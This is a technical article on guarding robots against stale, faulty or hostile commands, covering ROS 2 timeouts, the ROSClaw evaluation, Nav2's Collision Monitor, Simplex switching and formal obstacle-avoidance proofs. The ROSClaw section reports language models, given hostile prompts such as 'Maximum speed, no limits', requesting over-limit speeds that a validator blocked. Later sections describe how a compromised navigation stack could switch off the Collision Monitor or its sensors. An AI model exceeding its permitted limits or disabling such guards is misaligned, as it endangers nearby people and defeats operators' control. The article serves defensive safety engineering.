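In May 2026, a ROS developer started a discussion titled *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*. A ghost command is one that the network delays until the robot's situation has changed. For example, an order to go forwards might arrive after the robot has turned to face a wall. Some delivery settings make this worse by storing messages during an outage and releasing them in a burst.

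A simple timeout measures how long the robot has gone without a message. It detects silence but not delay, because an old message resets it on arrival. The robot can detect the delay only if the message carries the time when the sender created it.

Nav2's smoother measures a command's age from that timestamp, or from the command's arrival if it has no timestamp. In Jazzy and older releases of ROS 2, the smoother expects unstamped messages by default, so a command that spent three seconds in a queue is treated as new. Bursts are less of a problem, because the smoother keeps only the latest command and publishes on its own schedule. Ten old commands that arrive between two outputs cause one change of speed, which the acceleration limit restricts.

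A maintainer of ros2_control replied in the thread that its mobile-base controllers already drop commands with timestamps older than the timeout and output zero when no fresh command arrives. In releases after Humble, these controllers no longer support unstamped commands.

However, the smoother can prevent the wheel controller from rejecting old commands. In Nav2's Lyrical release, the smoother gives each output a current timestamp. A command that is already 0.8 seconds old passes the smoother's one-second check, leaves with a new timestamp, and then passes the wheel controller's stricter half-second check. In this setup, the wheel controller's timeout mainly detects a stalled smoother, so rejecting old commands sooner requires shortening the smoother's timeout.

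Remote operation has a further problem, because the operator's clock and the robot's clock may disagree. Another contributor to the thread recommended a method that uses only the robot's clock:

- The robot sends each video frame with a timestamp.
- The operator's device returns the timestamp of the latest frame along with each command.
- The robot ignores the command if that frame is too old, for example more than 500 milliseconds.

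This measures the age of the picture the operator acted on. It also catches a command that an attacker records and replays unchanged later. It doesn't catch commands from an operator's device that has been hijacked, because the device receives current frames and can attach a current timestamp to any command.

A source that writes its own timestamps can also date a command in the future. Nav2's smoother does not check for this, so the command stays valid until the clock reaches that time and the timeout then passes. This adds little while the attacker controls the source and can send a new command every cycle, but it matters when someone shuts down the hijacked planner and expects the timeout to stop the robot. An enforcer can prevent this by rejecting future timestamps and recording arrival times itself. The clock also needs protection. ros2_control times its own loop with a clock that never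 runs backwards, but it gives its controllers ordinary ROS time for checking the age of commands, so a change to the system clock could make old commands look recent.

The developer who opened the thread had built a guard that compared recent commands with odometry, braked when they didn't match and waited for fresh data before releasing control. Others objected that an instant stop is unsafe for many robots. The developer agreed that a 500-kilogram vehicle would need a controlled slowdown, though a 1-kilogram test robot could stop instantly. The developer later called hard stops at this point in the chain "an architectural mistake" and turned the guard into a monitor that only reports mismatches. A monitor alone seems reasonable for robots whose wheel controllers already check timestamps, but a robot with a basic driver still needs something that intervenes when a command is late.

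### ROSClaw

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most detailed test of a fixed speed limit on robots run by language models. ROSClaw connects OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, to ROS 2. The model controls the robot by calling eight tools, for actions such as publishing a message, sending a navigation goal or reading a camera. Before each call runs, a validator either allows it or blocks it and returns a reason. The log includes blocked calls, and a separate emergency stop works without the model.

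The validator rejects excessive speeds instead of reducing them to the limit. In the tests, its limits were 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second. It also has an *allowlist* of the only topics, services and actions the model may use. On the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, the model could publish velocity commands, send Nav2 goals and read sensors, but it could not call services or write parameters.

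The team ran four models from early 2026 on the TurtleBot3, then repeated the safety test on Unitree's Go2 robot dog and G1 humanoid. The test used ten hostile prompts, such as "Maximum speed, no limits". Each model received each prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3, for 100 runs per model, and five times on each of the other two robots, for 50 runs per model on each. The models' instructions included the limits and a requirement to obey them.

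| Model | TurtleBot3: runs with a blocked call | Blocked calls per run | Median overspeed request | Go2 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 × limit | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 × limit | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 × limit | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 × limit | 48% | 54% |

The validator blocked about 249 calls on the TurtleBot3, and Cardenas and colleagues report that no out-of-policy action ran on any of the three robots. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be chance (p = 0.29), but the spread across all four models is far too large to be. The rates were higher on the Unitree robots. The team attributes this to the robots' extra functions, such as gait modes and arm services, which give a model more ways to make a call outside the permitted set.

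These percentages measure how often the models produced forbidden commands, so they are weak evidence of the validator's strength. An attacker who controls the source can send a forbidden command every time. The perfect score is also partly circular, because the team counted an attempt only when the log contained a block. Any forbidden command that the validator wrongly allowed would have been left out. An independent recording of the commands reaching the base driver would have been a better test.

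The TurtleBot3 was also an odd choice for testing a cap of 1.0 metre per second, because its maker, ROBOTIS, lists a top speed of 0.26 metres per second for the Waffle Pi version that the team used. A forward command for 1.5 metres per second would have broken the policy, but the robot couldn't have carried it out. According to a ROS forum answer in *translation velocity of turtlebot3-Burger* (2018), the software on a smaller version of the robot already clamps larger requests to its maximum of 0.22 metres per second. So the TurtleBot3 runs show that the validator's speed comparison works, but not that it slowed the robot.

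The team also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on the TurtleBot3 with GPT-5.2. Both frameworks enforced the same limits throughout, but the team varied whether the model had access to them.

| Framework | Limits visible to the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Hostile runs with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
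| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that showing a model its limits reduces forbidden requests. This is plausible, but with 100 hostile runs in each condition, the 8-point drop for ROSA is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the 3-point drop for ROSClaw is less than one. The ROSA version with visible limits also described the allowlist, so the limits alone may not explain the drop. Displaying the limits doesn't weaken security, since the enforcer applies them either way.

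Rejecting commands contributed to failures on ordinary tasks. In 19% of failed tasks, the model kept sending the same blocked command. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4. ROSClaw had no way to break such loops, although the team planned to add a retry limit followed by a fallback or an emergency stop. The format check also rejected malformed parameters, such as a velocity that wasn't a number, which accounted for 38% of Llama 4's failures and 8% of Claude's.

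The models also took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn on average, longer than either of the ROS 2 timeouts above. If a model sends a single velocity command each turn, the robot stops between turns unless another program repeats the last command. While that program is running, the timeout no longer detects a stalled model.

Cardenas and colleagues describe ROSClaw's rules as "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates" and leave collision avoidance, workspace limits and formal verification to other layers.

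### What a speed check misses

A fixed speed cap reduces the damage from a collision but does not prevent one. It reduces the damage because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A 50-kilogram cart carries 225 joules at 3 metres per second and 25 joules at 1. The cap also limits how far a hijacked robot can get before someone intervenes. If a person takes three seconds to reach the emergency stop, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres, plus the braking distance. Preventing collisions requires a limit that depends on the distance to obstacles. ROSClaw has an optional check of this kind, which blocks forward motion when the lidar detects something within 35 centimetres.

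ROSClaw's speed guarantee covers only the velocity commands that the model publishes directly. When the model sends a navigation goal instead, Nav2's velocity commands don't go through the validator, and the robot's speed depends on Nav2's settings and the base driver. A model that can write parameters could change those settings, and one that can publish on another command topic could avoid the check. The allowlist is meant to prevent both, but it governs only calls made through ROSClaw. Any other program on the robot's network needs separate access control.

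A limit's name can also mislead. *Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulated robot arms in which a fixed safety layer checks the actions of skill modules that keep learning. The April version listed force limits among the constraints the layer could enforce and reported zero safety violations. The team later compared the paper's description with the released code and reported in a revision that the "force limit" never read a contact force.

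The code multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with a limit of 20, labelled in newtons. This is equivalent to limiting the command to 20/15, or about 1.33, in the simulator's units. An earlier step had already capped it at 1.5, so the check was a second, slightly stricter velocity cap. An arm that pressed slowly but hard against a person would never have triggered it. Anyone relying on a force limit should therefore find out which sensor it reads.

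The revision also withdrew the broader safety claim. In a new test with deliberately unsafe commands, the layer removed 98.2% to 100% of violations on five single-arm tasks, but only 34.9% on a sixth task that used two arms, because it checked the position of only one arm. Across all six tasks, it replaced 75% to 100% of actions with zero, mostly because a forbidden zone had been placed in the middle of the arm's workspace. No task succeeded with the layer on, but only one had succeeded without it, in 2% of runs, so the success rates alone are weak evidence of harm. The number of discarded actions, however, shows that the layer mostly worked by stopping the arm. The original evaluation had recorded violations but no success rate, so a layer that blocked every movement would have received a perfect score.

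## Speed limits that depend on the distance to obstacles

ROSClaw's optional lidar check blocks forward motion when an obstacle is within 35 centimetres, however fast the robot is going. But a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 70 centimetres to stop if it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it would hit the obstacle. An enforcer can avoid this by lowering the permitted speed as the obstacle gets closer.

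### How fast a robot can go and still stop

The stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time τ, which runs from the obstacle's appearance to the start of braking, the robot keeps its speed v and covers a distance vτ. It then brakes at a rate b and comes to rest after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b). To stop within a distance d, it needs:

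d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

Multiplying by 2b turns this into v² + 2bτv − 2bd ≤ 0, and the positive root of that quadratic is the highest permitted speed:

v ≤ b(√(τ² + 2d/b) − τ)

With d = 1 metre, τ = 0.2 seconds and b = 1 metre per second squared, the limit is about 1.23 metres per second. A slower computer might double τ, and a wet floor might halve b.

| | Limit with 1 m of clearance | Limit with 10 cm of clearance |
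|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 s, b = 1 m/s² | 1.23 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| τ doubled to 0.4 s | 1.07 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| b halved to 0.5 m/s² | 0.90 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Both | 0.82 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

At 1 metre the brakes matter more, and at 10 centimetres the delay does.

These limits help only if the enforcer uses the right values. If it still uses the dry-floor braking value on the wet floor, it permits 1.23 metres per second. At that speed the robot needs 1.75 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle 1 metre away at 0.87 metres per second. b therefore has to suit the most slippery floor the robot can reach.

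### When the source can accelerate between checks

The formula assumes that the robot doesn't speed up during the reaction time. That is reasonable if the enforcer sets the speed itself. If the enforcer only checks the speed at intervals and leaves the acceleration to the source, a hostile source can command maximum acceleration after each check.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derived a stricter condition for this case. Let A be the robot's maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between checks. Before the next check, the robot can cover vε + Aε²/2 and reach a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and regrouping gives:

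d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only while this holds. Otherwise it has to brake, or stay put if it has already stopped. With A = 1, b = 1, ε = 0.2 and an obstacle 1 metre away, the robot may still accelerate at speeds up to 1.04 metres per second, compared with 1.23 under the simpler formula.

A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera shows that a robot that follows this rule never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof leaves A, b and ε as symbols, so it holds for any values. At each check, the source can command the robot to brake fully, stay put if it has already stopped, or accelerate fully with any turning rate within its limits. The safe set here is every state in which the obstacle is farther away than the braking distance v²/(2b).

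The proof covers a robot that only drives forwards. It treats the robot as a point, so a real enforcer has to enlarge each obstacle by the robot's shape. To simplify the arithmetic, it measures distance along whichever of two fixed axes has the larger gap. An obstacle on the diagonal must therefore be up to 1.41 times as far away as one straight ahead.

The rule can restrict an honest source more than necessary, because it assumes full acceleration even when the source requests a steady speed. Another of the team's theorems lets the source request any acceleration within the robot's physical limits and uses the requested value in place of A. If the source requests constant speed, the simpler formula applies again and the limit returns to 1.23 metres per second. This version covers a hostile source as well as a faulty one, provided that something checks each request before the robot carries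 it out.

### Moving obstacles and passive safety

A person or another robot may be moving towards the robot at any speed up to V. The robot can take as long as ε + (v + Aε)/b to stop, so the obstacle can come closer by V times that. Adding this distance gives:

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

At a distance of 1 metre, the speed limit is 1.04 metres per second for a stationary obstacle and 0.35 for one that can move at 1 metre per second. If the obstacle can move at 2.4 metres per second, a slow jog, the robot may not accelerate at all at that distance. The paper's table of safe distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, apparently by mistake. For a robot and an obstacle both moving at 1 metre per second, with A = b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the table lists 0.61 metres, but the formula gives 1.70.

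No controller can keep a person from walking into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*, meaning the robot is stationary in any collision. The proof assumes only that obstacles move no faster than a speed V, so the guarantee fails if someone runs faster than that. A further theorem covers obstacles that can change speed and direction at any moment.

A passively safe robot can still stop where other traffic cannot avoid it, and a hostile source could choose such a place. *Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave room for the obstacle to stop too. If the obstacle takes τₒ seconds to react and brakes at a rate bₒ, the required distance grows by V²/(2bₒ) + τₒV. Someone who walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in half a second and slows at 1 metre per second squared needs an extra metre. The robot would then need 2 metres of clearance to travel at 0.35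 metres per second. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacle tries to stop.

### Errors in position, speed and braking

The team proved three more versions of passive safety for robots with imperfect measurements or brakes:

- If the position estimate can be wrong by up to Δp, the enforcer adds Δp to the required distance.
- If the speed reading can be wrong by up to Δv, it uses the measured speed plus Δv.
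- If the brakes may deliver only a fraction of their rated force, it reduces b by that fraction but still assumes full acceleration.

The table applies these rules to an obstacle 1 metre away, with A = b = 1 and ε = 0.2.

| | Stationary obstacle | Obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.04 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Position wrong by up to 10 cm | 0.97 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Speed wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 0.94 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
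| Brakes at half strength | 0.71 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

Each of Mitsch and colleagues' theorems handles one kind of error, and they left explicit treatment of errors in the measured distance to future work. They note that if a designer takes the error bounds from a probability distribution, the guarantee also becomes probabilistic.

### How Nav2's Collision Monitor handles a command

Nav2's Collision Monitor is a widely available enforcer that changes commands in response to obstacles. ROS Index's *Nav2 Collision Monitor* also describes a companion program, the Collision Detector, which monitors similar zones but only reports what it detects.

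The Collision Monitor normally comes after the path controller and the velocity smoother. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* tells builders to put it last, so that only it publishes to /cmd_vel. The monitor normally reads the sensors directly, not the planner's maps, so errors in those maps don't affect it.

The source code, Nav2's *collision_monitor_node.cpp* (2022), handles each velocity command as follows:

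1. It ignores the command if any value is infinite or not a number.
2. It collects obstacle points from every enabled sensor and expresses them relative to the robot. If an enabled sensor has no recent data, it orders a stop.
3. It checks the points against each *zone*, an area around the robot that the builder has defined. A zone triggers when it contains enough points, four by default.
4. It works out the velocity that each triggered zone allows and keeps the most restrictive. A stop overrides everything else.
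5. It publishes the result.

The Collision Monitor does all this only when a command arrives. If commands stop, it publishes nothing, and the robot depends on the timeout in its base driver.

Processing takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan of 360 points and up to about 20 milliseconds for a cloud of 24,000 points, so it adds little to the reaction time. The sensor timeout can add far more. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* gives a default of 2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels a metre. The program corrects old points for the robot's movement, but it can't account for a person who stepped out after the last scan. The tutorial's example raises the timeout to 5 seconds, while one in the configuration guide uses 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner, which is much better for a moving robot.

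### The four zone behaviours

Each zone has one of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What it does to the command | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sets it to zero | – |
| Slowdown | Multiplies it by a fixed ratio | 0.5 |
| Limit | Scales it down until forward speed and turning rate are both within fixed limits | 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s |
| Approach | Scales it down according to the predicted time to a collision | 2 s |

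Stop zones need to be deep enough for the robot's speed. The tutorial's stop zone reaches 40 centimetres ahead of the robot's reference point. If the robot's front is 20 centimetres ahead of that point, the robot has 20 centimetres left to stop. With τ = 0.2 and b = 1, that is enough for speeds up to 0.46 metres per second, slightly below the smoother's default cap of 0.5. The tutorial adds a slowdown zone that reaches 20 centimetres farther and cuts the speed to 30%.

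**Slowdown** is weak against a hostile command source because it scales the requested speed by a ratio and sets no maximum. At the default ratio, a request for 3 metres per second becomes 1.5. The velocity smoother normally caps requests first, but a program can bypass it by publishing directly to the Collision Monitor's input topic. **Limit** sets a maximum, so it is the better choice if the source may be compromised.

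**Approach** simulates the robot moving at the commanded velocity. If the simulated robot reaches an obstacle after t seconds, and t is less than the warning time T, the program multiplies the command by t/T. For an obstacle at distance x straight ahead, t is x/v, so apart from rounding in the simulation the output is:

v × (x/v)/T = x/T

The commanded speed cancels out, which is useful when the source is hostile. With the default T of 2 seconds, a robot 1 metre from a wall may travel at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and it can stop from that speed in about 23 centimetres.

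The simulation in Nav2's *polygon.cpp* (2022) doesn't model braking, however, so a badly chosen T can permit speeds from which the robot can't stop in time. If T is 0.5 seconds, the permitted speed at 1 metre is 2 metres per second, and the same robot would need 2.4 metres to stop. The simulation also tests only one position every 0.1 seconds by default. At very high commanded speeds, those positions are so far apart that the simulation could miss a thin obstacle between them if the robot is small. A speed cap that the command source can't bypass prevents this.

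### Settings that can change while the robot runs

Operators sometimes have good reasons to switch off part of the Collision Monitor. When a robot is at its charging dock, the dock may be inside a stop zone. GitHub's *Select the observation sources used with each polygon* mentions a forklift whose load blocks one of its sensors. A hostile command source can use the same controls to remove the limit.

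| Setting | Can it change while running? |
|---|---|
| The whole Collision Monitor, on or off | Yes, through a service call |
| Each zone, on or off | Yes, through a parameter |
| Each sensor, on or off | Yes, through a parameter |
| A zone's shape | Yes, if the builder has set it to come from a topic |
| Speed ratios, speed limits, warning time and minimum number of points | No, as of the March 2026 code |

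When the whole program is switched off, it skips every zone and passes the commands through, but it still stops the robot if an enabled sensor stops sending data, such as when a lidar is unplugged. Disabling the lidar through its parameter removes that protection, so the robot keeps driving without it.

By default, the approach behaviour takes the robot's outline from a topic that Nav2's local costmap publishes. An attacker who controls the navigation software could report a smaller outline, which would make the simulation predict collisions too late or miss them. The builder can prevent this by putting a fixed outline in the configuration file, which takes priority over the topic.

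Nav2's *exclusion_zone.hpp* (2026) adds a way for a builder to define regions where the program ignores sensor points. It also accepts parameter changes while running. An exclusion zone can hide a fixed part of the robot or a dock from the check, but a large one in front of the robot would also hide people.

Whether a hostile source can use these controls depends on where it runs. A language model that can only publish velocity commands can't reach them, but Nav2's task logic can, because Nav2's *toggle_collision_monitor_service.hpp* (2025) provides a ready-made step for switching the Collision Monitor on or off. An attacker who has compromised the navigation software therefore needs no further access to switch the monitor off. To keep the limit in force in that case, the builder has to prevent the navigation software from calling the service or writing the parameters.

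### False stops in narrow places

Mitsch and colleagues calculated safe speeds for a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared and checks for obstacles every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor with the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, it may travel at up to 1.48 metres per second if obstacles are stationary, or 0.77 if they can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway, with the nearest obstacle 25 centimetres away, these limits fall to 0.61 and 0.12 metres per second. A robot that can accelerate and brake twice as hard but checks only every 0.1 seconds can't go through the doorway if obstacles may move at 2 metres per second.

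Much of this caution is unnecessary when the nearest obstacle is the door frame. One proved version gives each obstacle its own top speed, so the frame can have V = 0 while a person has a higher value. But the robot then has to distinguish people from door frames, and the software that does this must also be trusted. If it mistakes a person standing still for a post, the guarantee no longer covers that person.

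Another version measures the obstacle's distance from the curve the robot will follow. A robot driving round a small circle may travel 4 metres in a second while staying within 64 centimetres of where it started. The basic condition counts all 4 metres, while this version lets the robot keep circling if the obstacle is far enough from the circle.

In Nav2, a triggered stop zone blocks every movement, including one away from the obstacle. If the obstacle is a wall, waiting won't free the robot. A compromised command source could therefore put the robot out of service by driving it close to a wall. Builders can reduce the problem with zones that change with the commanded velocity, so that a command to reverse activates a zone that reaches farther back and less far forward.

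By default, the Collision Monitor also stops publishing about a second after it stops the robot. A system outside Nav2 can then drive the robot clear, but its commands bypass the Collision Monitor, so they need a separate speed limit.

### Blind spots and approaching obstacles

The minimum of four points prevents stray readings from stopping the robot, but it can also cause the robot to miss thin objects. A scanner with 360 points per turn has about 1.7 centimetres between neighbouring points at a distance of 1 metre. A chair leg 3 centimetres wide returns one or two points there, too few to trigger a zone. The leg is certain to return at least four points only when it is within about 43 centimetres. Lowering the minimum would help but would cause more false stops.

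For depth cameras and other sensors that produce point clouds, the Collision Monitor's default settings keep only points between 5 and 50 centimetres above the floor. A tall robot could therefore drive its upper body into a tabletop above that range.

For robots that can't see in every direction, Mitsch and colleagues prove *passive orientation safety*. The robot must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve, and anything that comes from outside that area is responsible for avoiding the robot. This suits lanes where everyone can tell which way a robot is facing, but it suits a warehouse less well because two robots with narrow forward views could still collide when their paths cross. The proof covers forward motion only, so a robot with no rear sensor also needs a rule that blocks or severely limits reversing, since a hostile source can send a negative speed.

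The approach behaviour treats every obstacle as stationary. Suppose a person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second and the reaction time is 0.2 seconds. The person covers 20 centimetres before the robot can begin to brake, so passive safety requires the robot to be braking or stationary once they are that close. With the default warning time, the approach behaviour may still permit up to 0.1 metres per second at that distance, so the robot could be moving when they collide, though the impact would be slight. A stop zone that extends well beyond 20 centimetres from the robot's edge prevents this when the person is walking, but not when they are running.

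According to Nav2's documentation, the Collision Monitor has no hard real-time safety certification, unlike the safety scanners it imitates. It runs on an ordinary computer, and a delay there lengthens τ while the zones stay the same size. It also depends on correct sensor data, so a builder can add a fixed speed cap to limit the damage if the sensors miss an obstacle.

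## Switching to a trusted backup controller

A speed cap or stop zone changes individual velocity commands but leaves the command source in control of the robot. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, transfers control from the source to a simpler program when the robot is about to become unsafe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software on running machines, and later used it for security.

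It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the robot's job, but nobody has proved it safe. Here it is the command source.
- A *backup controller* is simple and trusted. On a wheeled robot it may do nothing but brake.
- A *decision module* checks at regular intervals which of the two should drive.

The trusted part includes the backup controller and the decision module, but not the source.

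### The switching rule

The decision module has to switch to the backup controller while the robot is still in the safe set. In this design, the safe set depends on what the backup controller can do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is already outside the safe set.

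Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the general rule. The source may stay in control only if both of these hold:

1. Every state the robot could reach before the next check is within its limits.
2. Every state it could be in at the next check is in the safe set.

If either fails, the backup takes over immediately. "Could reach" has to cover every command the source might send.

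Suppose a cart stands 2 metres from a wall. It can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared. The module checks it every 0.2 seconds, and a hostile source always commands full acceleration towards the wall.

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance left at next check | Distance needed to stop from there | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 0 m/s | 1.98 m | 0.02 m | Source |
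| 0.4 s | 1.92 m | 0.4 m/s | 1.82 m | 0.18 m | Source |
| 0.8 s | 1.68 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.50 m | 0.50 m | Source |
| 1.2 s | 1.28 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.98 m | Source |
| 1.4 s | 1.02 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.72 m | 1.28 m | Backup |

At 1.4 seconds the cart is still more than a metre from the wall, but another 0.2 seconds of acceleration would make a collision certain. The backup controller brakes, and the cart stops 4 centimetres short of the wall. If the module had waited until the next check, the cart would have hit the wall at about 1.06 metres per second.

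### Handing control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control from the backup. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the condition that triggered the switch clears. A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval.

The unlatched design can switch back and forth rapidly, which is called *chatter*. A cautious braking estimate makes this more likely. Suppose the module in the example assumes braking at 1 metre per second squared, to allow for a wet floor, but the floor is dry and the cart brakes at 2. After 0.4 seconds of braking, the cart is slow enough for the module to hand back control. The source accelerates the cart again, and 0.2 seconds later the backup has to step in. If the source keeps doing this, the backup takes over six times between 1.4 and 3.6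 seconds. The cart never touches the wall, so the guarantee holds, but the abrupt changes in speed will probably throw off anything loose on top. Hobbs and colleagues also mention that chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board.

One way to reduce the switching is *hysteresis*, requiring a larger safety margin to return control to the source than to let the source keep it. Another is to keep the backup in control until the cart stands still. Neither ends the switching if the source is hostile, because the source can back the cart away from the wall and drive at it again. Something outside the source's control has to approve the release, at least after a few takeovers, to limit the number of switches. An attacker could then deliberately get the robot locked out. This does little extra harm if the robot can safely stand still, since a hostile source could already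 stop it by commanding zero speed.

Filters that adjust each command continuously, covered in the next section, may also prevent chatter, but sources disagree. Hobbs and colleagues write that these filters eliminate it, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as a weakness of such filters and a reason to prefer Simplex.

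### Checking the backup while the robot runs

Classic Simplex requires a proof in advance that the backup controller works from every state in the safe set. That proof is easy for a cart that brakes in a straight line but hard for a group of robots that have to avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check at run time.

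Their decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe forever, for example because it ends with the robot parked. In each cycle:

1. The source proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a full sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, it replaces the stored one.
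4. The robot carries out the first command of whichever sequence is now stored.

If the new sequence is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the robot keeps following the old one. The source regains control as soon as the module accepts a sequence that begins with the source's command.

The proof is a short induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the module only replaces it with another safe one. The guarantee therefore holds even if the backup controller is faulty or hostile, although a hostile one could keep the command source from ever driving the robot. The trusted part is now the decision module, its stored sequence and its model of the robot.

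Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation with 12 robots that had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and every robot arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In a second test, simulated F-16s flew towards one another, with a neural-network collision avoidance system as the backup.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
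|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone were safe too, but they forced large detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes.

The check could be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so looking 30 seconds ahead for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 8 seconds, while the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the check finishes late, the aircraft safely keep following the stored sequence, but the command source loses control. For seven ground robots with simpler motion, the check took about 2 milliseconds, even with disturbances included.

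### Components that have to switch together

A robot may have several untrusted programs, such as a mission planner and a navigator, and giving each one its own backup isn't always enough. Phan and colleagues use the example of a rover that must never run out of power. It has no map, so the only return route it can rely on is the one it took out.

In the component-based version, each program has a *contract* that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other programs. The mission planner's backup sends the rover to the last charging station it passed. This backup assumes that the navigator can reach the station on a known amount of energy, which the ordinary navigator doesn't guarantee. The navigator's own backup does guarantee it, by retracing the recorded route, so the navigator must switch to its backup when the planner does.

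The planner's decision module switches when the battery level B falls to:

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + e) × F

E₁ is the most energy the rover could use before the next check, E₂ is the energy it needs to turn round, and E₃ is the energy it needs to undo whatever it did in that time. F is the energy it has used since leaving the charging station, and e allows for error in retracing the route.

A halting enforcer can't ensure that a robot eventually returns to its charger, but it is possible to enforce a related rule that the robot always has enough power to get back. This rover follows that rule, so a hijacked mission planner can waste its time but can't leave it without the power to return.

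In a Matlab simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and arrived with 0.07. This small remainder is a sign of a tight switching condition, as Phan and colleagues say, but they set e to zero and assumed that the rover could stop instantly. If the return trip had used 0.3% more energy than expected, the rover would have run out of charge on the way.

### A verified safety net for following waypoints

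*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents a Simplex enforcer whose proof covers everything from the equations of motion to the machine code. A planner supplies waypoints, and an untrusted controller steers and accelerates the robot towards them.

Each waypoint has a position (x, y) relative to the robot, a curvature k for the arc that leads to it, and a permitted speed range from vl to vh. The robot is always at the origin, facing along x, so in the model the waypoint moves towards the robot:

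x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

A prime means a rate of change, and a is the acceleration. On a straight path, k is 0 and x shrinks at speed v. The robot never reverses, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. No real robot follows an arc exactly, so the model widens the arc into a band with a tolerance ε, and the waypoint counts as reached when the robot is within a distance ε of it.

The monitor condition has two parts. The first, *Feas*, checks that the waypoint is ahead, that the robot is inside the band, and that the speed range is wide enough for the robot not to jump across it in one cycle. The second, *Go*, checks the acceleration. It must be between −B and A, the limits of the brakes and motor, and must not make the speed negative. The speed must also either be no higher than vh, both now and at the next check, or leave enough room to slow down:

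(1 + |k|ε)² × (vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B)) + ε ≤ D

D is the larger of |x| and |y|. The first two terms in the long bracket are the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the third is the distance it needs to brake to vh. The factor in front accounts for the inside of a curve being shorter than the outside. A matching test checks that the robot can speed up to vl in time.

For example, if a robot is moving at 3 metres per second towards a waypoint straight ahead, and the speed limit there is 1 metre per second, the distance to the waypoint determines whether it may accelerate. With A and B at 1 metre per second squared, T at 0.2 seconds and ε at 1 metre, the robot may accelerate at the full rate only while the waypoint is at least 6.24 metres away. On a curve with a 5-metre radius, this minimum distance rises to 8.55 metres. If a decision fails either test, the fallback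 brakes as hard as possible.

The speed range applies only at the waypoint, so a hostile controller can make the robot move much faster on the way there. The robot therefore still needs a fixed speed cap.

Bohrer and colleagues proved two theorems in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The safety theorem is that the robot is within the speed range whenever it is at the waypoint, whichever permitted decisions the controller makes. They proved it by showing that, through every cycle, the robot stays inside the band and can still reach the speed range in time by fully braking or accelerating.

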